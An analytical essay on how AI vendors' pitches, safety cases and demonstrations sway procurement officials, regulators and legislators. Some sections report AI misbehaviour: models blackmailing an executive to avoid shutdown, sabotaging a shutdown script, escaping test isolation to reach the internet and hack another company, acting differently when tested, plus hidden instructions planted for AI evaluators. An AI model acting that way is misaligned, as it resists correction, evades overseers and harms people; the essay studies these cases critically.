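These cities acquired most of their AI without open competition. Employees used free tools, accepted donated ones, or bought cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card. Cities could also adopt a contract that another government had negotiated. One city's generative AI trial cost $5.

Public bodies set spending limits for purchasing cards on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk. This is true of stationery, but a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to the company that runs it. In some cities, employees could start using such a tool without telling anyone. No committee compares it with a rival, so a good website or a friendly sales call may be enough to persuade an employee to use it.

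However, someone buying a cheap subscription can usually try the product first, while a committee considering a large contract often can't. The employee with the purchasing card may therefore have a better idea of how well the product works than the ten evaluators have of theirs, but know less about its legal and privacy risks.

Cities get some AI without any sales pitch, when suppliers add it to software they already use. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Other cities could not switch off AI features in software they depended on.

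Persuasion also can't explain every bad purchase. One city required a review of all AI purchases, and its reviewer rejected a supplier for calling basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers elsewhere had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. In those cases the reviewer was not misled, but somebody else made the decision.

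### What suppliers write about themselves

Many US agencies now ask suppliers to describe their AI systems on a standard form, the GovAI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions on topics including training data and test results. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues used a published three-point scale to score how much 39 completed forms disclosed. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

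Suppliers were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Other forms gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No form reported results on a public test dataset, so an agency could not use the forms to compare two products.

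Some suppliers answered the question about performance by citing a business benefit. One reported that its product cut the time taken to write a report by 70% to 90%. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how good the reports are. If a report used to take an hour and now takes 12 minutes, the saving is 80%, but it falls to 30% if an official then spends 30 minutes correcting the report.

The interviews suggest why the forms read like this. The coalition of governments behind the FactSheet publishes many completed forms in a searchable register, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer sees. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some officials also preferred a sales pitch to technical detail, including one who cared only how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. An official can reasonably ignore the programming, but would need the missing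 test results to know whether the product solves the problem.

Suppliers also had reasons to withhold information that were unrelated to poor quality. Public records laws might let competitors read what suppliers wrote to an agency. Companies that build on another firm's model often don't know what data it was trained on. In Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, by contrast, senders mainly withheld information when it was unfavourable.

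A blank answer to the performance question is therefore weak evidence against a product. Suppose that 40% of products are adequate, and that suppliers leave the question blank for 50% of the adequate products and 60% of the inadequate ones. A blank should then lower an agency's estimate of the chance that a product is adequate from 40% to only about 36%. A refusal to answer in a confidential meeting would be stronger evidence, because fear of competitors would be a less plausible explanation.

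Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. They measured how much suppliers disclosed, but not whether the answers were true or led any agency to buy something.

### A company that said it had predicted a war

Rhombus Power, based in Palo Alto, California, says the software it sells to the US military can predict attacks. In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published an investigation of the company, *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*. According to POGO, Rhombus claimed to have predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China-India border, often weeks ahead.

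Rhombus's most impressive claim was that its software had forecast Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Chief executive Anshu Roy said it had done so months in advance, "almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he wrote that the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* gives another version, in which Rhombus predicted the start of the invasion with 80% certainty and was right to within a day.

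All three versions could be true if the company updated its forecast as the invasion approached, but a buyer would need to know what it had predicted and when. A correct forecast in October 2021 would have been extraordinary, but one in mid-February 2022 would have added little, because the US government was by then publicly warning that Russia might invade within days.

The buyer would also need to see the forecasts that were wrong. A company that guesses one date in a 120-day period, and counts itself right if it is within a day, has a 2.5% chance of success because its guess covers three of the 120 days. If it names a new date every week for 16 weeks, and the dates are far enough apart that the guesses don't overlap, it covers 48 days and has a 40% chance that one guess will be right. It can then truthfully tell customers about the correct guess. Nothing in the reporting shows that Rhombus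 did this. A dated list of all its forecasts about Ukraine, which a customer had received before the invasion, would show whether it did.

Rhombus told this story at a security summit in Singapore, at a White House event, on CNN and in foreign policy magazines. At a Washington exhibition in June 2025, visitors to its booth could watch slideshows about its successful predictions on virtual reality headsets. The company picked these examples, and the headsets only made them more vivid.

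### Twenty-five thousand correct predictions

Roy also said that Rhombus's Ambient software made about 32,000 predictions in total in 2023 and that about 25,000 of them (78%) were accurate, The New Republic reported. That sample is far larger than any demonstration could offer.

It is also about 88 predictions a day, so few of them can have been about invasions. To interpret the figure, a buyer would need to know how often the predicted events happen. If they happened 5% of the time, a program that always predicted "no" would have been right 30,400 times out of 32,000, far more often than Ambient. If they happened half the time, the same program would have been right only 16,000 times, and Ambient's record would look good. The two are equally accurate when the events happen about 22% of the time. Like the port's warning tool, Ambient could still be useful below that rate if it caught some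 of the events, because the simple program would miss them all.

The figure might also be evidence of good calibration. If Ambient had attached 80% certainty to every prediction, as Rhombus reportedly did for Ukraine, it should have been right about 80% of the time, and 78% is very close. But the 78% depends on how Rhombus judged accuracy. "Tension will rise on the border this month" is much easier to count as correct than "troops will cross the border on Thursday".

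Roy gave the figure in a podcast interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. SCSP (2025) had named Rhombus as the lead sponsor of its exhibition that year. The notes to SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Anshu Roy* acknowledge the sponsorship and say that Roy had demonstrated the platform at an earlier SCSP summit. Sponsorship doesn't make the figure false, but an official who heard the interview, visited the exhibition and saw the demonstration would have heard from the same company three times.

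### What the military found

The best evidence against the pitch comes from people who used or worked on the software. POGO concluded from emails, military assessments, and interviews with former employees and officials that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff at at least one military command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures.

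A military assessment should count for more than a magazine article or a former employee's opinion, because its writers could see how the software performed on their own work. But "often" is too vague to establish how frequently the software failed. Software can also fall short of a spectacular claim and still be worth its price, and poor performance at one command wouldn't show that the Ukraine forecast was false.

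A former Rhombus vice president also sued the company in 2026, alleging that it failed to report foreign contacts and that it mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" the capabilities of products it sold abroad. A company spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence to corroborate the allegations. Neither the former vice president nor a law firm working for Rhombus is a neutral source.

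The Pentagon kept buying from Rhombus. In June 2025 The New Republic reported that the company was nearing the end of a five-year Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and was negotiating for another five years. POGO reports a contract worth up to $200 million and cites a Pentagon announcement from September 2025, which suggests the negotiations succeeded. Actual payments may be much lower than these limits.

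A second contract is some evidence in the company's favour, because by then the department had years of experience with its products. However, Rhombus sells two main products: Ambient, which makes predictions, and Guardian, which uses a language model to help the Pentagon prepare budgets. The department may have wanted Guardian. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, moved a Rhombus platform into use in 2020. DIU's *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making* describes the platform's purpose as improving planning, budgeting and other decisions. A commander who knew that the budgeting software worked might too readily expect the forecasts to be reliable as well.

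### Was it the pitch or the connections?

About a dozen well-known national security figures also supported Rhombus. One was Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who said in 2023 that the company was helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. Flournoy advised Rhombus and was managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy that helped the company pitch to military leaders.

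A famous adviser can influence a purchase by making the pitch more believable. An official might reason that someone with Flournoy's experience and reputation would not support a product that didn't work. This is partly fair, since a public failure would embarrass the adviser. But a company's adviser, like Goldman's disciple, may praise a product whether or not it works.

An adviser can also influence a purchase by getting the company a meeting or calling somebody senior, without changing anyone's opinion of the product. In one email that POGO obtained, Roy asked Flournoy for help with funding at the Special Operations Command and suggested that "it would be best if you talked to the Commander". Military officials warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, several times to stop going around official contracting channels.

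This suggests that the pitch and the connections mattered at different stages. A forecast of an invasion gets people interested in a product they haven't used. Staff who thought the product was failing no longer believed the pitch, but their objections could matter less if the company dealt directly with their superiors. Critics call such work "shadow lobbying". Kyle Rempfer, who wrote the investigation, suggested in Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) that officials find a strategic consultant or adviser less alarming than a lobbyist.

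Separating the effect of the pitch from that of an adviser's call would be difficult even with complete records. An investigator might compare commands that saw only the pitch with commands that also got a call. If three out of ten bought in the first group and six out of ten in the second, the calls would seem to account for three extra purchases. But Rhombus asked Flournoy for help when a deal was in trouble. The comparison would understate the calls' effect if companies save their best contacts for deals they expect to lose, and overstate it if they use them where a commander is already keen.

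### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies' pitch for its security scanners was easier to check. The scanners use AI to pick out weapons as people walk through with their bags. Evolv marketed them to schools as faster and more accurate than metal detectors, claiming they could find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners. According to the complaint, the scanners missed some weapons in schools and raised alarms for harmless items such as laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used in a stabbing. The school made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

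That sequence shows how two honest demonstrations could together mislead a buyer. A presenter can trigger the alarm with a knife on a sensitive setting, and have ten visitors carry laptops through without an alarm on a less sensitive one. A school needs the scanner to detect knives and ignore laptops on the same setting. If 1,000 students arrive each morning and half set off a false alarm, staff have to search 500 bags. At 20 seconds each, that takes nearly three hours of staff time, which a head teacher who bought the scanners to save labour would not expect.

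Independent testing did not fully protect buyers either. The BBC reported in 2023 that testers had found Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, but that the public version of their report left out this result. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but the company could have shown schools the full results in confidence before they signed.

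Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on whether its claims were false. The settlement led to a legally binding order that bans Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Many of the contracts ran for several years, so without the order some schools would have had to keep paying after they discovered the problems. Evolv said the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology.

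This account includes Rhombus and Evolv because journalists or regulators investigated them. Cases chosen because something went wrong cannot show how often demonstrations mislead public bodies. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to pick purchases at random, including ones nobody complained about, and compare what the supplier showed with how the system later performed. They could also test products that cities had rejected.

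### When AI writes the bids and scores them

By 2026 the written part of the pitch was changing too, as agencies began to receive large numbers of bids written with AI. AI encourages companies to bid more often by making proposals cheaper to write. If a proposal costs $20,000 to write and the contract would bring a profit of $200,000, a company should bid only if its chance of winning is above 10%. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the threshold falls to 0.25%, so even companies with almost no prospect of winning have a reason to bid for everything.

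Research funders faced a similar problem earlier. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each researcher to six grant applications a year, after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The number of AI-written bids for public contracts is harder to establish, because a good one looks like any other bid.

A well-written proposal or an intelligence report in the standard format is weaker evidence of care once AI can produce one in an afternoon. But AI also makes a small firm with a good product and no professional bid writers less likely to lose at the first stage.

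More bids also take longer to read. Agencies can respond by skimming them or by using AI to help score them, and companies already sell software for AI-assisted scoring. Two of the supplier executives Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked on evaluating proposals.

Presentation can also sway AI evaluators. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same points. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude wrongly preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Those models are now old, and the difference between them suggests that stronger models are harder to fool in this way. A bidder could also hide instructions to an AI evaluator in a bid, where a human evaluator would not see them. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give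 a favourable review.

People who see an AI's score may simply follow it, as evaluators in the MIT Solve experiment tended to. Procurement officials might be less likely to do so because they often have experience of similar bids, or more likely because they have many other bids to read.

A lawsuit over a $450 million US Army contract may test how far an agency can rely on AI to evaluate bids. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reported in August that a company had accused the Army of using AI inappropriately to make the award. The Defense Department increasingly uses AI in what it calls "high-impact" evaluations of bids. The company's claim is an allegation, and bidders challenged contract awards long before evaluators had AI.

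To find out whether the AI changed the outcome, someone would need the AI's scores, the officials' own scores and a record of which came first. If officials scored the bids first and reached the same ranking, the AI probably made no difference to who won, even if the Army broke a rule by using it. If they saw the AI's scores first, matching rankings would be much weaker evidence of this, because the officials might have accepted the AI's mistakes. Evaluators who had not seen the AI's scores could rate the bids again, but a different winner would not prove the AI wrong, since two human panels can also disagree.

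## What persuades the regulators and legislators who decide on AI?

Regulators usually judge a system from documents written by the party that wants approval. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, as the safety engineer Kelly (2011) pointed out in a talk, so it makes sense to have them explain what they built.

AI companies now write such documents about their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and noted that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in reporting requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

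A document written for a regulator deserves more trust than a sales brochure, because a company that lies in it may face a fine or lose its permission to operate. But the company still chooses what to test and what to emphasise, unless a law gives that choice to an outside auditor. A regulator can therefore read a document in which every statement is true and not notice that nobody tested for the most dangerous failure.

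### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and rail, defence and several other industries now use them.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The safety case's main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the case has to define each of those words. The pump counts as adequately safe if its makers have reduced the risk from every known hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The three hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developer turns each hazard into a smaller claim, then keeps dividing that claim until evidence can directly support each part.

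One branch of the case might look like this, with invented evidence:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump will not give a dangerous overdose |
| Argument | The pump has a cut-off at the maximum safe dose, and the cut-off is reliable |
| Evidence | Engineers triggered the cut-off 299 times, and it worked every time |

The 299 tests rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence, which may not be good enough for a device that thousands of people wear. The argument also helps critics find weaknesses. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital's record of an overdose. An undercutting challenge accepts the evidence but questions whether it supports the claim. For example, the engineers may have tested new pumps, while patients use theirs for years. A regulator who received only the test results, without the argument,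 might not think to ask about the pumps' age.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, most probably after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

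BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and that the fatal fire hazard was in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

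Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He complained that military safety cases in general were long and obscure, often to justify the bill and give the report a "thud factor". He also warned that elaborate diagrams of an argument can make the people who draw and read them overconfident.

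Few people read the Nimrod argument properly, so its reasoning can't have persuaded many of them. They seem to have been reassured because a large professional document existed and other organisations had accepted it. Nobody at QinetiQ had read the reports, so its signature was no more informative than the agreement of Goldman's disciple, even though it looked like a second opinion.

Presentation was only part of the problem. BAE also withheld information, and many of those involved already assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it predated the permanent refuelling equipment, which BAE's predecessor fitted in about 1989, and the air force's much heavier use of the aircraft from the late 1990s. The fleet was also ageing.

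### Does a safety case hide danger from its readers?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will mostly collect reasons to think so. The regulator then reads those reasons in the order the team chose, and may start to think like the team instead of trying to prove it wrong.

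Some engineers doubt that this happens to regulators. In a mailing-list discussion of Leveson's view, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Ladkin, 2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, from the same debate, a contributor who had worked with assessors using safety cases reported no systematic bias among those assessors. Some companies presented the same case for the same equipment in civil aviation and under a safety-case regime. These are informed impressions, but if assessors in both systems were equally biased, comparing the two would not reveal the bias.

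*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. Defenders of safety cases reply that good practice can limit the bias. In Hawkins's method, developers stop after each step of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, and independent reviewers examine it later.

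Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter and written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" as a reminder not to assume safety. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and similarly suggest that hospitals may get more from a safety case that sets out the risks than from one that tries to convince a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

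In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether safety cases make systems safer than other uses of the same money would. They take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but point out that most other safety methods are also untested. A regulator deciding whether to ask for a safety case should therefore consider what it would read instead. A biased safety case may still be easier to challenge than a table of test scores with no argument.

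### Safety cases for AI models

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company manages the risks of its models from training to public release.

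According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The first people to judge whether a model is safe enough therefore belong to the organisation that built it.

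A figure in the same report shows why the argument matters as well as the evidence. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure excludes the time needed to detect a problem and decide to stop the model, so a regulator might wrongly conclude that an escaping model would be free for only 35 seconds. In September, an agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not halt the job for two and a half hours. It now halts a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access, which should remove most of the delay if the monitoring works.

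OpenAI also relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If each layer missed one dangerous action in ten, all four together would miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten if the actions that got past one layer also got past the others. A model that can tell when it is being watched might defeat several layers at once, so a safety case must include an argument that the layers are independent as well as a list of them.

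Neither invented result should appear in a real safety case as a precise estimate of risk. The abstract of *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any proposed method for calculating confidence in a safety argument would give trustworthy results in practice.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the AI versions more generally in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They object that many are written only after a model is finished, and justify its release on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because the test flights didn't crash. They also criticise an example that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining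 why the evidence is enough. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools.

OpenAI proposes requiring documentation before training continues. This meets part of the first objection, since a case written then can still change how the company trains the model. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on those tests.

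Outsiders could find more if companies gave them more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

### What clearance of a medical AI device means

Medical devices provide the longest record of regulators approving AI. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. It cleared nearly all of them through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and if its technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of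 safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the older one.

To clear a device, the FDA therefore compares it with an earlier product. Clearance doesn't show that the device improves patients' outcomes when doctors use it, or that it will perform equally well in every hospital. US rules forbid companies to suggest that clearance is official approval, but a hospital director who sees "FDA-cleared" on a slide could easily read it that way.

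*Not All AI Health Tools With Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) looked for published studies of 521 authorised devices. It found clinical validation for 295 (57%) and none for the other 226. Only 22 had been through a randomised controlled trial.

A larger and more recent count, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025), used the FDA's public summaries of 903 devices listed up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). For the remaining 180, the summaries didn't state whether there had been one. Only 12 devices had a randomised study.

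A missing study doesn't mean that a device is bad, and the counts combine devices that need different levels of evidence. If software only measures the volume of a heart chamber, comparing its measurements with an expert's may be enough. Software that tells a doctor which patients can safely wait for treatment needs stronger evidence, because its value depends on what happens to those patients.

Comparing each new device with an older one can also let quality slip. In an invented example, the first device in a line detects 95% of tumours, and the regulator accepts each successor if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The fifth successor could detect only 85%, although each decision looked reasonable. Many new devices are better than the ones they replace, but a buyer can guard against a decline by asking for results measured against doctors'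 final diagnoses, not against the previous product.

Nobody can tell from the public counts whether persuasive applications misled the FDA. Its reviewers see confidential test data that isn't in the summaries, so they may have had better reasons for a clearance than outsiders can find. The FDA also doesn't normally publish the applications it turns down, so it's hard to know how often it rejects devices that would have helped patients.

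### Demonstrations of danger

In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI with a recording that sounded like him. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the hearing, where senators and witnesses discussed whether the government should license powerful AI models.

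The same questions apply to the recording as to a supplier's demo. Someone who wanted people at the hearing to take the risk seriously chose it. The audience heard only one recording and wasn't told how many attempts it took or how many listeners it fooled. A skilled impressionist might have managed something similar, although a voice clone is cheaper and can imitate almost anyone whose voice is online.

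Even so, the recording proved that software could produce a convincing imitation of a senator, which was all it needed to prove. A single success matters more here than in the fraud-software demonstration, because a criminal can discard the failures. But it couldn't show how often criminals would clone voices, how much they would steal, or whether licensing would stop them. These depend on

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

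and the demonstration showed only that the chance of success was above zero.

Later demonstrations have included more data. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email agents at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic also ran control versions with no threat to the model and no conflict with its goals, and in those the models didn't blackmail anyone.

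The 96% still applies only to a situation that researchers designed to leave the model few other options. In a related test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The model may behave worse when it treats the situation as real, or the runs may have differed in some other way. A legislator who heard only "AI blackmails its users 96% of the time" would get a false idea of how often this happens, even though the test result is accurate.

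A less frequent behaviour can make an equally dramatic clip. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. A presenter who recorded 32 runs at that rate would have a 90% chance of capturing at least one act of sabotage:

1 − 0.93^32 = 0.90

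Palisade published the number of runs, so readers don't have to guess how many ordinary ones it left out. Even 7% would be alarming for a model that controls important equipment.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises studies of AI scheming by comparing them with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues still considered scheming a risk worth studying. A control group would make a demonstration to legislators less dramatic but much more informative.

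By 2026 some of the evidence came from real incidents rather than staged scenarios. In July one of OpenAI's research models got around the controls on an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Nobody had planned the incident to impress an audience, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. The September incident showed that it wasn't unique. To estimate how often this happens, a regulator would still need to know how many similar tests ended without an escape.

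Those who demonstrate that AI is dangerous have interests too. A nonprofit may need donations, and a company can make its product look powerful by calling it dangerous. But a company that discloses that its model hacked another firm risks investigations and lawsuits, so the disclosure is more credible than a demonstration that carries no such risk.

### When people expect too little

The best defence of alarming demonstrations is that they correct most people's tendency to underestimate AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

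Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, but they had reached 94% by September.

If legislators share this bias, a genuine demonstration can make their beliefs more accurate, even when the presenter chose it for effect. A legislator who thinks AI still can't imitate a voice will plan badly for fraud, and one recording can correct that belief in a minute. A careful report might do the same, but only if the legislator reads it. In the experiment with US state legislators, stories and expert information attracted about equal interest.

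Todd's result does not justify every frightening clip. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong in the same direction. This makes them weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of errors spread over several decades. Many of the forecasts were also about abilities or revenue, and someone who underestimates how well a model does mathematics may still overestimate how often criminals will misuse it.

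Underestimating AI also affects how legislators judge both its dangers and its benefits. A legislator who expects too little of it may fail to prepare for cloned voices, and may also reject software that would find cancers earlier. A demonstration of danger corrects the first mistake but could make the second one worse. A hearing meant to correct the underlying belief would show both the harmful and the useful things current models can do, preferably on tasks the committee had chosen.

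### How little is known about regulators themselves

Almost all of this evidence concerns documents and demonstrations, or the people who make them. It doesn't show how a polished safety case changes a regulator's judgement, because researchers seem not to have given regulators the same case in different forms and checked whether they found its flaws. The arguments over confirmation bias rest mainly on accident inquiries and engineers' experience. The Nimrod officials were deciding about an aircraft they already flew, and had more reason to accept it than an outside regulator would.

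Regulators might be harder to persuade than the lay participants in laboratory experiments because they read many applications, can demand more tests, and expect the applicant to present the system favourably. They may also face deadlines and depend on the applicant's expertise, and this dependence would make them too lenient. At the same time, they may get blamed more for a visible accident than for a useful product that never reaches the market, which would make them too cautious.

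Legislators' judgement is just as hard to observe. A senator's vote may reflect party policy, local employers or a bargain over another bill, so a vote that follows a frightening demonstration doesn't show that the demonstration changed anyone's mind. Blumenthal had evidently decided that AI was dangerous before he played the recording. Before the other senators heard it, nobody asked them how likely they thought voice-cloning fraud was, and nobody asked whether they had changed their minds by the end of the hearing.

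## Which safeguards keep presentation from deciding the outcome?

A board can protect itself from a persuasive presentation by basing its decision on an acceptance test, in which the buyer or regulator sets the tasks and pass mark before seeing any results. Nobody seems to have compared boards that use such tests with boards that don't, so the case for them rests on evidence about their separate steps, much of it from outside AI.

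### Write down the pass mark first

Before the supplier visits, a board considering fraud-detection software writes down what it would use the software for, which result would make it buy and which would make it refuse. It sets a specific pass mark, such as "Clerks must confirm at least 60 of 200 flags." If the requirement were only "The software must be accurate", members who enjoyed the demo could decide afterwards that almost any result was accurate enough.

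People adjust their standards to suit a candidate they like. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found that participants hiring a police chief gave more weight to whichever credentials the male applicant had. The preference for men disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

Researchers adjust their standards too. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart and lung trials funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. The trials also changed in other ways over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

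### Use cases the supplier has never seen

The ministry then draws closed claims at random from its own files and runs the software on them without letting the supplier see them first. The sample has to include claims that nobody investigated at the time. Otherwise the software will look good whenever it flags the claims the clerks suspected, and missing the frauds they never suspected won't count against it. Somebody will have to investigate the neglected claims now, which is the expensive part of the test.

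Scores on public tasks are a poor substitute for scores on held-out ones. Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, compared models' scores on a public benchmark of office work with their scores on its own held-out extension. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 85.6% to 62.9%. The new tasks may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorised the public ones. But a buyer who relied on the public scores would have ranked Claude Fable 5 last of the five leading models, at 78.6%, even though it had the highest held-out score, 65.3%.

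A small organisation can run its own tests of AI without a statistician. Epoch AI, a research group, recommends testing AI on tasks that staff do regularly and retesting as models improve. It tried this on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. A model below that standard may still be worth using where its work is easy to check.

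### How many cases are enough

Suppose the ministry also wants the software to copy each claimant's rent from the form into its records. It will accept the software only if a test rules out a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of an unbroken run of correct copies would be

58 cases: 0.95^58 = 5.1%

59 cases: 0.95^59 = 4.8%

The ministry therefore needs 59 successes in a row. Requiring a perfect record would reject many good systems, but a longer test can allow a few failures and still rule out a 5% failure rate.

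| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

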